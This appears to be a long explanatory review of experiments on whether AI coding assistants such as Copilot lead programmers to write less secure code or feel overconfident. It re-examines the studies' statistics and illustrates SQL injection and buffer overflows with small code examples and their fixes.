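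Only the file task stated a security requirement, and most participants still failed it. One participant first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the rule about /safedir. The assistant returned a function that checked only whether the path began with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. Assisted participants were also more likely to mishandle symbolic links (p = 0.019). Those who succeeded either already knew to find a file's real location before checking it or learned this online. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less.

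On the C task, the assisted group had a slightly larger share of secure answers and a smaller share of insecure ones. The assistant often replied in JavaScript or Go instead of C. Participants took about 31 minutes on this task, compared with 11 to 14 on the others. Some solved an easier version without commas, which left fewer chances for a security mistake.

Participants who had the AI assistant introduced significantly more integer overflows, which occur when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. A standard C integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Code that multiplies negative numbers by −1 to make them positive fails for the lowest one, because its positive counterpart doesn't fit. Random tests would almost never find this fault, since only one input in about 4.3 billion triggers it.

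The C result is consistent with the New York University experiment, which used only C and found little added risk. Sandoval (2026) acknowledges in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that results could differ for web tasks, where injection flaws are common.

### Why injectable code passes an ordinary test

The database task shows most clearly how code can work and still fail a security audit. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. The assistant often wrote code that built the command by string concatenation, which means joining pieces of text. An invented function with the same flaw looks like this:

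```javascript
function addStudent(name, age) {
  db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
}
```

A programmer might test it with the name Ada and the age 20. The database then receives this command and adds one student, as intended:

```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Ada', 20)
```

Now suppose that a user of the website enters the following as a name: `Eve', 99), ('Mallory`. The function puts it into the command unchanged, and the database receives this:

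```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Eve', 99), ('Mallory', 20)
```

The apostrophe after Eve ends the name early, so the database reads the rest of the user's text as part of the command and adds two students. This attack is called SQL injection. An extra student is fairly harmless, but with a different "name" an attacker might copy a password from another table into this one or, on some systems, delete the table.

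The usual fix is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the values separately:

```javascript
function addStudent(name, age) {
  db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
}
```

The question marks are placeholders for the values, and the database treats anything put there as data. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows the same technique in Java. Both functions add Ada correctly, so a functional test with ordinary names can't distinguish them, but an auditor can quickly see the difference. A test with the name O'Brien would also reveal it, because the apostrophe breaks the first function's command and causes an error.

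Perry and colleagues watched the screen recordings to find where mistakes came from. In the assisted group, 12 people wrote injectable code, and the researchers traced 10 of these flaws to the assistant. This is good evidence that the assistant supplied the flaws, but weaker evidence that it made them more common, since some of those 10 people might have written injectable code without help.

### Participants who tested only for function

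Several participants checked the assistant's code, but only to see whether it worked. One, who had 44 years of programming experience but had never taken a security class, asked for a signing function and received one that lacked an import statement. The participant worked out from the error messages that the ecdsa library was missing, then wrote tests, saw the code pass them, and submitted it. The tests confirmed that the function produced signatures, but they could not establish whether the library was safe to use.

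Another participant, with one year of experience, got JavaScript from the assistant on the C task and added "function in c" to the request. The next version worked for positive and negative numbers but left out the commas, so the participant asked for them. The final version reserved too little memory for its result, could overflow, and ignored errors from library functions, but the participant's tests did not catch these problems.

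By the usual standards of programming, both people made a real effort to check the code. They ran it, noticed what was missing and fixed it. Their tests covered the behaviour they wanted, but the vulnerabilities were in behaviour nobody had asked for.

The researchers had told all participants that the problems were security-related, but only 1% of requests to the assistant mentioned security or safety. These requests came from about two people. One of them added "make this more secure" to a request on the C task.

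### Confidence, trust and copying

After the tasks, participants rated their agreement with statements about their work, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I think I solved this task securely". The assisted group's average agreement was higher than the control group's on every task. The 2022 version of the paper lists the average ratings of participants whose answers were insecure.

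| Task | With assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Signing | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| File sandbox | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SQL | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The direction is the same on all five tasks, but some of these averages rest on very few people. In that version, only one control participant wrote injectable SQL, so the 2.0 average is one person's rating. Perry and colleagues give no significance tests for the ratings. As with any agreement scale, the ratings can't be used to quantify overconfidence, and the wider question of overconfidence also depends on other experiments.

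Within the assisted group, people with insecure answers were more confident on some tasks than people with secure answers. On the file task, those with insecure answers rated their security at 3.9 on average, compared with 3.3 for those with secure answers. The pattern was the same on the encryption and C tasks, but on the SQL task people with secure answers were more confident.

On every task, assisted participants who gave secure answers trusted the AI less to produce secure code than those who gave insecure answers. In the paper's final version, average trust on the file task was 1.5 for the secure group and 4.0 for the insecure group, but the 1.5 comes from at most four people. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53, but the 1.0 is a single rating because only one assisted participant signed securely.

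Distrust may have made people check more carefully. Or people who knew more about security may have recognised bad suggestions, fixed them, and trusted the assistant less as a result. Participants rated their trust only after the work, so we can't use the ratings to distinguish between these explanations.

Participants gave some reasons for trusting the AI. One who was weak at JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Another, unsure about a requirement for the key, wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

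The logs show how often people copied the assistant's replies into their editor.

| Share of AI replies copied | Encryption | Signing | File sandbox | SQL | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without security experience | 22.4% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| With security experience | 9.2% | 16.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 0% |

Participants without security experience copied far more of the AI's replies than the others did on the encryption and SQL tasks, and about as many on the remaining tasks. The percentages look low partly because participants made 4.6 requests per task on average, so copying one reply per task would give a rate of about 22%.

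Counting copied replies also misses much of the assistant's influence. On the file task, participants copied only about 5% of replies, yet 73% of assisted participants made symbolic-link mistakes that the researchers traced to the AI. Many people evidently adopted its approach without pasting a whole reply.

To measure this looser kind of acceptance, Perry and colleagues compared each submitted answer with the most similar AI reply and calculated how much text had changed. They found significant edits in 87% of secure answers, while the amount of editing in the other answers varied widely. Editing may have removed flaws, but people who knew how to write secure code may also have written most of it themselves.

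Some participants also adjusted the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Participants chose whether to change the setting, so the gap may mostly reflect who was more engaged or experienced.

### Testing the statistics

In the abstract of their paper, Perry and colleagues write that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". In their abstract for a 2023 workshop, they write only "less secure". The stronger wording spread, and *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) repeats it in its review of earlier research.

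Three of the paper's comparisons support the word "significantly" at the usual threshold of p < 0.05: insecure encryption (0.017), secure signing (0.039) and SQL injection (0.041). The paper's regression analysis gives weaker support. It estimates how much the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer after allowing for security classes, student status and years of programming.

Across all five tasks, the assistant's effect has p = 0.056, just above the threshold. The estimated coefficient of −0.63 means the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the published standard error, runs from 0.28 to 1.02 times the control group's odds, so the data are consistent with anything from a large harmful effect to almost none. An ordinary regression treats one person's five answers as unrelated, so the real uncertainty is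 probably somewhat greater.

For the separate tasks, the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is needed because running five tests makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent and the assistant had no effect, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold that rises with its rank. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones.

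| Task | p for the assistant's effect | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| SQL | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| File sandbox | 0.562 | 0.05 |

None of the assistant's effects is statistically significant after the paper's own correction. On the C task, the estimated effect favours the assistant.

The SQL comparison also has a statistical problem. The paper's text reports injectable code for 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group, which means 12 of 33 people and 1 of 14. The reported p of 0.041 matches a chi-squared test on these counts, but that test uses an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. With 13 injectable answers among 47 people, the expected count in the control group is about 3.9, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 5.

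Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It asks how often 13 injectable answers, dealt at random among the 47 people, would be split at least as unevenly as they were. The probability that exactly x of them land in the control group is

P(x) = C(14, x) × C(33, 13 − x) ÷ C(47, 13)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This gives 0.4% for x = 0 and 3.5% for x = 1, or 3.9% together. A two-sided test also counts equally unlikely splits in the other direction, here 7 or more in the control group, which add 3.3%. The total is about 7.2%, so p is 0.07 and the result misses the threshold.

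The same test can be run on the other main comparisons. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and does not appear in the paper.

| Outcome | With assistant | Control group | p in the paper | Fisher's exact test (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption: insecure | 17 of 33 | 2 of 14 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Signing: secure | 1 of 33 | 3 of 14 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| File sandbox: secure | 4 of 33 | 4 of 14 | none given | 0.21 |
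| SQL: injectable, by the text | 12 of 33 | 1 of 14 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| SQL: injectable, by the results table | 12 of 33 | 3 of 14 | none given | 0.50 |

Fisher's test tends to be cautious with small samples, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.07 shouldn't decide anything by itself. The last row matters more, because the final paper's results table has 21% of the control group (3 people) writing injectable code, while its text still has 7% (1 person). In the 2022 version, the figure was 7% in both places. The researchers probably regraded some answers and left the old figure in the text, because the other SQL percentages in the final text match the new table. If the table is right, the SQL difference between the groups could easily be chance.

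The encryption result is the most robust of the five, but it also depends on very few people. Between the two versions, the grade for one control participant's answer changed from "insecure" to "partially secure". With the earlier grade, the count would be 3 of 14 and Fisher's p would rise from 0.024 to 0.11.

The results still favor the control group on four of the five tasks. Across all the tasks in the final results table, assisted participants gave fully secure answers in 31 of 165 cases (19%), compared with 22 of 70 (31%) for control participants. That gap is sizeable, and with only 14 people in the control group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size on any single task. The results are reasonable evidence that this 2022 assistant made some security mistakes more likely, especially in encryption, but they are too limited to establish how much more likely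 or to confirm the SQL result. The recordings are firmer evidence of a narrower point, that people accepted flawed code after it had passed the tests they chose to run.

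## Experiments that found little or no added risk

Two other experiments with early assistants did not find the harm that Perry and colleagues reported. Participants in both wrote C, where programmers manage memory themselves and a small mistake can create a serious vulnerability. Sandoval, who led the larger experiment, argues that if an assistant leads people to write serious vulnerabilities, one would expect to see it in C.

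### The shopping-list experiment

Sandoval and colleagues recruited students from an operating systems course, an application security course and a student chat group, and offered each $50. When they explained the study, they mentioned security as one thing they might measure. Students could search the web but could not ask other people for help.

The shopping list was a linked list, a chain of records in which each record stores the memory address of the next. Students had to write functions that add, remove, update and swap items, find the most expensive one, delete duplicates, and save the list to a file. The researchers made this harder than the textbook version, for example by numbering positions from 1, although programmers usually count from 0.

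The assistant imitated GitHub Copilot. Whenever a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second, it showed a suggestion in grey, which the student could accept or type over. The suggestions came from code-cushman-001, an OpenAI model that the researchers chose for its speed. They capped each suggestion at 64 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 250 characters, so students usually saw a few lines at a time.

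Of the 105 students who signed up, only 58 handed in code, 29 in each group. This weakens the experiment, because random assignment makes groups comparable at the start but doesn't keep them comparable as people drop out. If the assistant kept weaker students going who would otherwise have given up, the assisted group would end up with more weak programmers, and the assistant would look worse than it was. The equal group sizes suggest that about as many people dropped out of each group, but the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed.

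### Testing each function separately

Of the 58 programs, 19 (33%) did not compile. An ordinary test suite would score all of these zero, even if the only problem was a typo in one function.

The functions also depend on each other. To check that a student's function removes the second item correctly, a test must first create a list and add at least two items, using the student's own functions for both. If the function for adding items is broken, the removal test fails too, even if the removal code is correct.

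Sandoval and colleagues solved both problems with split testing. They split each program into its functions, keeping any helper code a function needed, and tested each function alongside the researchers' correct versions of the others. A function that still didn't compile failed all its tests.

The researchers also had to account for functions that students never wrote. In the starter file, each function was a placeholder that only reported an error. Some hidden tests check that a function reports an error, for example when the position is negative, so an untouched placeholder would pass them. They therefore gave credit only for functions that the student had changed.

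Split testing locates faults well, but it gives credit for parts of programs that never ran as a whole. These scores therefore don't measure how many students submitted a usable shopping list.

The assisted group did slightly better on every measure of functionality. They wrote more of the functions, and more of their functions compiled, passed the visible tests and passed the hidden tests. None of the differences was statistically significant.

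For comparison, the researchers had three OpenAI models write the whole assignment without a human, ten times each. If a function didn't compile, the model tried again, up to ten times. These programs did slightly worse than the assisted students' programs on the visible tests and slightly better on the hidden ones. Reviewing the suggestions therefore gave the students no apparent advantage on edge cases over unreviewed code, although the models also benefited from never leaving a function half-finished.

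### A function that works until the name is too long

The function that writes an item's description into the caller's memory, list_item_to_string, shows how code could pass the visible tests and fail both other checks. The following invented version has the same flaws as the one that Sandoval and colleagues describe:

```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
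            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

sprintf fills in the quantity, name and price and writes the result to the address str. For three cartons of milk, it writes "3 * milk @ $1.50 ea". This text takes 20 bytes, including the byte that marks its end, and passes a visible test that compares it with the expected answer.

One of the hidden tests passes the function a null pointer, which points to no valid memory. The function crashes when it writes there, so it fails the test.

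The audit found the worst flaw. The function sprintf does not enforce the 100-byte limit set at the top of the students' file. If a user enters a 120-character item name, the full text needs 136 bytes, and sprintf writes the last 36 over whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses the name carefully may be able to change other data or even take control of the program. This is an out-of-bounds write, which ranked first on MITRE's 2022 list of dangerous weaknesses.

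The repair is small. The related command snprintf accepts a maximum length and cuts the text off there:

```c
    if (head == NULL || str == NULL) return EXIT_FAILURE;
    snprintf(str, MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
             head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
```

Hardly anyone used it correctly, with or without AI. The auditors counted 12 out-of-bounds writes in the 13 control-group versions of this function that passed the visible tests, and 20 in the 20 assisted versions that passed. When nearly everybody makes a mistake unaided, an assistant cannot make it much more common. In 2026, Sandoval looked back at the experiment and wrote that a high error rate in both groups "can swallow the difference" between them.

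A high baseline rate of flaws can't have hidden every difference between the groups, though. The auditors found only about 0.3 severe flaws per function in the code that saves the list to a file, so the assistant could have raised the rate considerably there, but the rate was the same in both groups.

### What a non-inferiority test establishes

A small experiment may be unable to detect a difference between two groups, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equal. Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a new drug's side effects are no worse than an old one's. They use a non-inferiority test, which Sandoval and colleagues borrowed.

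The test starts by assuming that the new treatment is worse by more than some tolerable margin, and then looks for evidence against that assumption. Here the margin was 10%. If μ₁ is the average rate of flaws with the assistant and μ₀ the average rate without it, the two hypotheses are:

- assumed at the start: μ₁ > 1.10 × μ₀
- accepted if the data contradict this: μ₁ < 1.10 × μ₀

Suppose the control group averages 10 severe flaws per 1,000 lines, which puts the limit at 11, and the assisted group averages 9, which is 2 below the limit. If the standard error of that gap is 1.1, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors and p is about 0.03, so the researchers can conclude that the assistant doesn't raise the rate of severe flaws by more than 10%. If the students vary more and the standard error is 2, the same averages give p = 0.16, and the researchers can't draw that conclusion. In this kind of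 test, a small, noisy sample makes it harder to show that the assistant adds little or no risk.

In the real data, the test for ruling out an increase of more than 10% in severe flaws per line gave p = 0.04 for functions that compiled. For functions that also passed the visible tests, it gave p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold, although the assisted group's average was 22% lower than the control group's. There were fewer of these functions, so the average was less certain. The difference between 0.04 and 0.06 matters little, but the experiment narrowly failed to rule out such an increase for working functions, which are the ones people would actually use.

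Sandoval and colleagues say that their margin is a judgement. They picked 10% because medical trials often use that figure, and they published their data so that others could try a different margin. A bank might not accept 10% more severe flaws in exchange for faster programming, and a 5% margin would have made both p-values higher.

The test also does not measure how good the control group's code was. As Sandoval notes, code that is no worse than the control group's can still be unsafe, and both groups wrote many bugs.

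### Flaws per line or per function

Both of these p-values are for flaws per line. The result is different when flaws are counted per function. The totals row of the paper's results table gives 2.21 severe flaws per compiling function with the assistant and 2.09 without it.

Those totals don't match the sums of the table's eleven rows, one for each function, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The next table shows both sets of counts, with the assisted group first.

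| Severe flaws, assisted v control | From the printed totals | From adding up the rows |
|---|---|---|
| All functions that compile | 451 v 290 (+56%) | 443 v 306 (+45%) |
| Per function that compiles | 2.21 v 2.09 (+6%) | 1.96 v 1.81 (+8%) |
| Per function that passes the visible tests | 2.24 v 2.14 (+5%) | 2.11 v 2.13 (−1%) |

The assistant increased severe flaws by about half, increased them slightly, made no difference, or reduced them by a fifth, depending on the denominator.

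The increase of about half mostly reflects how much the students finished. Assisted students produced more functions that compiled, and unwritten functions add no flaws to the count. Assisted students were also more likely to finish some of the functions where both groups made many mistakes. If the control group had finished the same mix of functions as the assisted group while keeping its own flaw rate for each function, it would have had 426 severe flaws, about 4% fewer than the assisted group's 443.

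Extra lines lower the rate per line, and assisted students submitted an average of 281 lines, compared with 248 for the others. The two rates also weight students differently. The researchers calculated the rate per line for each student and averaged the results, so a student who finished two functions counts as much as one who finished eleven. They calculated the rate per function by pooling all the functions, so students who finished more functions count for more.

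The assistant made little difference to the number of flaws per function. But an observed increase of 6% or 8% is so close to the 10% limit that a non-inferiority test with 58 students would be unlikely to succeed. The experiment is good evidence against a very large increase, but it can't exclude one of 15% or 20%.

The results also varied by function. Assisted students had more severe flaws in the function that updates an item (3.67 against 2.71) and fewer in the one that finds the most expensive item (0.63 against 1.00). Among functions that passed the visible tests, they tended to do worse on reading and printing data and better on more complex logic. With eleven functions to compare, some of these differences are likely due to chance.

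### Where the flaws came from

The researchers logged every suggestion that a student accepted and wrote a program to match these suggestions to the final code, even if the student had changed up to half of the text. They then traced all 564 flaws in the assisted group's code, including minor ones.

| Assisted group | Written by the student | Suggestion kept as it was | Suggestion edited by the student |
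|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lines | 60% | 16% | 18% |
| Share of flaws | 63% | 16% | 20% |

The students introduced 63% of the flaws and the model's suggestions 36%, but the students had also written most of the code. Per line of code, the students and the model were about equally likely to introduce a flaw. Sandoval and colleagues think this makes sense because the model predicts the most likely continuation of the code it is given, and so tends to match that code's quality.

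Editing apparently did little to remove flaws. Edited suggestions made up 18% of the lines and contained 20% of the flaws. Students often changed details such as variable names but left the bug in place. In the Stanford study, by contrast, participants had heavily edited most of the secure answers.

The matching can also miss some of the assistant's influence. If a student read a suggestion, rejected it and typed something similar from memory, the researchers' program might count that code as human-written.

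One type of flaw shows how suggestions and students' own code can influence each other. The function that adds an item to the list receives the address of the item's name. It should copy the name, but a flawed version keeps only the address. If another part of the program later frees that memory and reuses it, the list will contain whatever is now stored there. The flawed version still works in a simple test because nothing has reused the memory yet.

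The researchers found this flaw at least once in the final code of 24 of the 29 assisted students. For 17 of the 24, it first appeared in a suggestion. One student received 20 suggestions with the flaw, accepted 10 and submitted a program that contained it five times. Another received 69 and accepted 5. But two students wrote the flaw without ever receiving a suggestion that contained it. Once the flaw was in a student's file, the model usually suggested it again. This fits with the flaw being more common in the assisted group than in the control group, even though the overall rates were close.

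### An easier and a harder problem with Copilot

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) set out to check the conflicting results of the Stanford and New York experiments. They recruited 25 people, mostly graduate students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and had each of them solve two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. They varied which problem came first and which was solved with Copilot.

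In the first problem, participants wrote a function that signs a user in with a name and password. In the second, they wrote a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file. They had an hour for each problem and knew that their code should be secure. For each problem, they could run a basic test, but the researchers withheld an advanced test with harder inputs, such as a file with several transactions.

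Two people independently checked every solution for a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transaction problem. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.96). The security score is the percentage of listed weaknesses that a solution avoids:

score = 100 × (1 − weaknesses found ÷ weaknesses possible)

A sign-in function with two of the 11 weaknesses therefore scores 81.8. The researchers analysed only solutions that compiled and passed the basic test, which left 20 for the sign-in problem and 18 for the transactions.

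| | Sign-in: with Copilot | Sign-in: without | Transactions: with Copilot | Transactions: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 81.8 | 81.8 | 54.2 | 41.7 |
| Mean score | 77.3 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Mean number of weaknesses | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Participants took longer and scored lower on the transaction problem, so Asare and colleagues treat it as the harder one. They conclude that Copilot helped on the harder problem and made no difference on the easier one. Their explanation is that people who struggle stop worrying about security and just want code that runs, while the security of Copilot's suggestions doesn't change. This is plausible and fits with participants editing slightly fewer of the accepted suggestions on the harder problem (17% against 22%).

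The evidence for this finding is thin. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.36 for the harder problem and 0.44 for the easier one). Judging by the published counts, the result for the harder problem is based on only 10 solutions with Copilot and 8 without it. On the easier problem, the medians were equal, but the mean was worse with Copilot. Across both problems, the mean score was 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without it.

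Comparing each person's scores with and without Copilot doesn't help much either, because almost everyone scored higher on the easier sign-in problem. Of the 17 people with valid solutions to both problems, 8 scored higher with Copilot and 9 without it, but these numbers mostly reflect who happened to have Copilot for the sign-in problem.

The largest differences on the harder problem were in how programs handled file names. A path traversal flaw, the same kind as in the /safedir function, appeared in 4 of 10 solutions written with Copilot and 7 of 8 written without it. Across 12 weaknesses, though, chance alone could easily produce one gap this large. In the Stanford study, by contrast, the assisted group did worse on the file task.

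### Which differences could explain the conflict

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python, JavaScript, C | C | C |
| Model | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 | GitHub Copilot |
| Interface | Separate panel, copy and paste | Inline completion | Inline completion |
| Time | 2 hours for six tasks | 2 weeks for eleven functions | 1 hour for each of two problems |
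| Visible tests | Participants' own | Basic tests supplied | Basic test supplied |
| Main security measure | Share of people with a secure answer | Severe flaws per line and per function | Share of listed weaknesses avoided |
| Sample | 33 assisted, 14 control | 29 assisted, 29 control | 25, each with and without Copilot |

GitHub's *Quality is key* (2025) reports a larger trial in which 202 Python developers were asked to write code that passed a set of unit tests. Those with Copilot passed all the tests more often. This can't settle whether Copilot adds risk, because the developers were working towards known tests. The trial therefore can't show which faults they would have missed without them. GitHub also had reviewers check the code for readability, but not for vulnerabilities.

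The results may conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Stanford data are consistent with anything from a large harm to almost none, and the New York data do not rule out a modest increase per function. An assistant that made code slightly less secure could have produced all three results.

Asare and colleagues think the results conflict mainly because each team tested a different tool. That may be part of the reason, but the strength of the model doesn't explain the difference. Perry and colleagues' experiment was the one that found harm, even though, as they point out, their model was more powerful than the one used in New York.

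The interface is a more plausible explanation for the difference in results. Stanford participants asked for whole functions, and someone who copies a whole function also accepts its choice of library and method. The New York students received a few lines at a time and wrote most of the code themselves. But the Waterloo participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions, so inline completion doesn't make people selective. No team gave people the same tasks with both interfaces, so the effect of the interface alone is unknown.

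Differences between the tasks probably explain more of the pattern than anything else in the table. In the encryption and signing tasks, security depends largely on one early choice, such as which library to use, and the assistant often made that choice for people. In the shopping list task, most of the severe flaws were missing checks, which students were just as likely to leave out without the assistant.

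The C task was the only one of the Stanford experiment's five tasks that gave no evidence of harm. It is weak support for the view that AI assistants add little or no risk, because no participant pasted the assistant's replies on that task, so the assistant had little opportunity to do damage.

The Waterloo results also show that the language can't be the whole explanation. Those problems were in C but allowed the injection and file-path flaws typical of web software, and Copilot did not clearly make the solutions less secure. On the harder problem, 9 of 10 solutions with Copilot and 7 of 8 without it were open to SQL injection. An assistant can lower security only where programmers would otherwise have avoided the flaw, and hardly anyone avoided it on that problem.

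Extra time probably matters less than expected. The New York students had two weeks, yet nearly all of their working versions of list_item_to_string could write past the end of allocated memory. The Waterloo participants had an hour per problem and also showed no clear harm from Copilot. Security warnings can't explain the conflicting results, since all three teams mentioned security to participants in some form.

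The Stanford and New York studies measured security differently, so their results could conflict even if participants behaved identically. In the Stanford study, a single bad choice of cipher made the whole answer insecure, while the New York study added one to its count for each severe flaw. If an assistant replaced two missing checks with one flaw that gave an attacker full control, the New York count would fall, but a Stanford grader would mark the answer insecure.

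A later experiment by Mousavi and colleagues used tasks closer to those in the Stanford study. Professionals worked with Java security libraries, and those who had a version of Copilot running on the newer model GPT-4o produced more working code, but their code was not significantly more secure. The result suggests that AI help with security libraries doesn't always make code less secure, though security was low in both groups.

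## Whether AI help makes people overconfident

Perry and colleagues made two claims about people with an AI assistant: that they wrote less secure code, and that they were more likely to believe it was secure. The second claim would matter even if the first were wrong, because someone who feels sure of a program has little reason to check it. To conclude that an assistant makes people overconfident, a researcher has to establish four things:

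- People with an assistant rate their code as more secure than people without one do.
- Their code is not in fact more secure.
- The assistant causes the difference in ratings.
- The ratings express what people really believe.

The claim needs all four. If the code improved as much as the ratings did, for example, people would be right to feel surer.

### Ratings from 159 developers

The Stanford ratings support the premise that assisted programmers feel surer, but the control group had only 14 people. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 159 developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The developers wrote the part of a Python website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version.

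The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security. They gave each working program one point for storing passwords properly and one point for each of four common web vulnerabilities it avoided. Participants also rated the security of their own solution, apparently on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 | 41 | 50 |
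| Mean self-rated security | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Mean audit score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Self-ratings were slightly higher with AI, though Jost and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. Audit scores were higher too. The researchers concluded that Gemini made no significant difference to security, because a test across all three groups gave p = 0.077 and the comparison between paid Gemini and no AI gave p = 0.065. These results don't establish that the code was equally secure. The people with paid Gemini may have felt slightly surer because their code was slightly better.

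All three groups were still far too confident. Their average rating was above 5, while the average program failed about three of the five checks. Nearly every program was open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it. Developers who don't think of an attack can't lower their rating to account for it, whether or not they use AI.

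The researchers excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished for breaking the rules on AI use: 7 from the group without AI, 14 from the free group and 9 from the paid group. This weakens the comparison between the groups, because the people who remained may differ in ways that affect both their confidence and their code.

### Two Java tasks with and without Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues had 44 developers each do one task with Copilot and one without, and varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot. On each task, they could compare 22 developers who had Copilot with 22 who didn't. Developers had two hours in total and could search the web in both conditions.

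Copilot helped people get their programs running. On the easier task, opening an encrypted connection, everyone produced working code, but people took 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder task, getting permission to read a user's Google mail, 10 of 22 people (45%) produced working code without Copilot and 20 of 22 (91%) with it. The average time on this task was 62 minutes without Copilot and 23 with it. The difference in working code remained significant after the researchers allowed for experience and other background (p = 0.007).

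Security was nearly the same with and without Copilot. Nobody met the audit's strict standard, and the rates of individual mistakes were close. On the connection task, 19 people without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or failed to specify one. Two people without Copilot and one with it wrote code that accepted any certificate, so an attacker could pose as the server. On the mail task, two people sent sensitive data over an unencrypted connection, both without Copilot.

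After each task, the developers rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection task, with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Connection task, without | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Mail task, with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Mail task, without | 14 | 3 | 5 |
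| Both tasks, with Copilot | 31 | 10 | 3 |
| Both tasks, without | 31 | 5 | 8 |

Mousavi and colleagues count disagreement as recognising that the code was insecure. By that measure, fewer people recognised the problem when using Copilot on both tasks, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect. The combined totals are 3 of 44 with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2, if we ignore that the same people appear in both conditions.

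The apparent effect of Copilot depends on whether we count the people who agreed that their code was secure or those who disagreed. In each condition, 31 of 44 people agreed. Copilot users were less likely to disagree and more likely to choose the neutral answer.

The statement "I solved this task securely" also combines two claims, that the task was solved and that the solution was secure. On the mail task, 12 of the 22 people without Copilot lacked fully working code. Someone who hasn't solved a task should disagree with the statement, whatever they think about their code's security. That could account for the extra disagreement among people without Copilot. The ratings on the connection task are easier to interpret because everyone's code worked. On that task, fewer people with Copilot thought their code was secure (14, against 17 without it).

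Working code can't explain the security ratings in Perry and colleagues' Stanford study in the same way. On the encryption task, 79% of the control group wrote a correct solution, compared with 67% of the assisted group, yet the control group rated its solutions as less secure than the assisted group did. This is one reason not to dismiss the Stanford result, even though the later experiments don't clearly reproduce it.

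### Existing and added overconfidence

Most of the Java developers were overconfident, with or without Copilot. Among those who used it, 70% wrongly believed their code was secure, and a researcher who studied only that group might have blamed the assistant.

Let c stand for mean confidence and s for the share of secure programs, so that overconfidence is c − s. With the subscript 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for people without it, the overconfidence that the assistant adds is

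(c₁ − s₁) − (c₀ − s₀) = (c₁ − c₀) − (s₁ − s₀)

The increase in overconfidence is the rise in confidence minus the rise in security. An assistant can therefore make people more confident without making them more overconfident, or the reverse.

| Invented figures | Mean confidence | Share secure | Overconfidence | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 40% | 30 points | |
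| Assistant A | 75% | 55% | 20 points | −10 points |
| Assistant B | 70% | 25% | 45 points | +15 points |

People with assistant A are more confident than the control group, but their code has improved by more than their confidence. Those with assistant B haven't noticed that their code has got worse, and are no more confident than the control group.

In the Copilot experiment, no program was fully secure, so s is zero in both conditions and any difference in overconfidence comes from confidence alone. If agreeing with the statement counts as full confidence and anything else as none, overconfidence was 70 points both with and without Copilot. Copilot raised it by about 14 points on the mail task and lowered it by about 14 on the connection task. A more lenient audit would lower both overall figures, but probably wouldn't create much difference between them, since the rates of individual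 mistakes were so similar in the two conditions.

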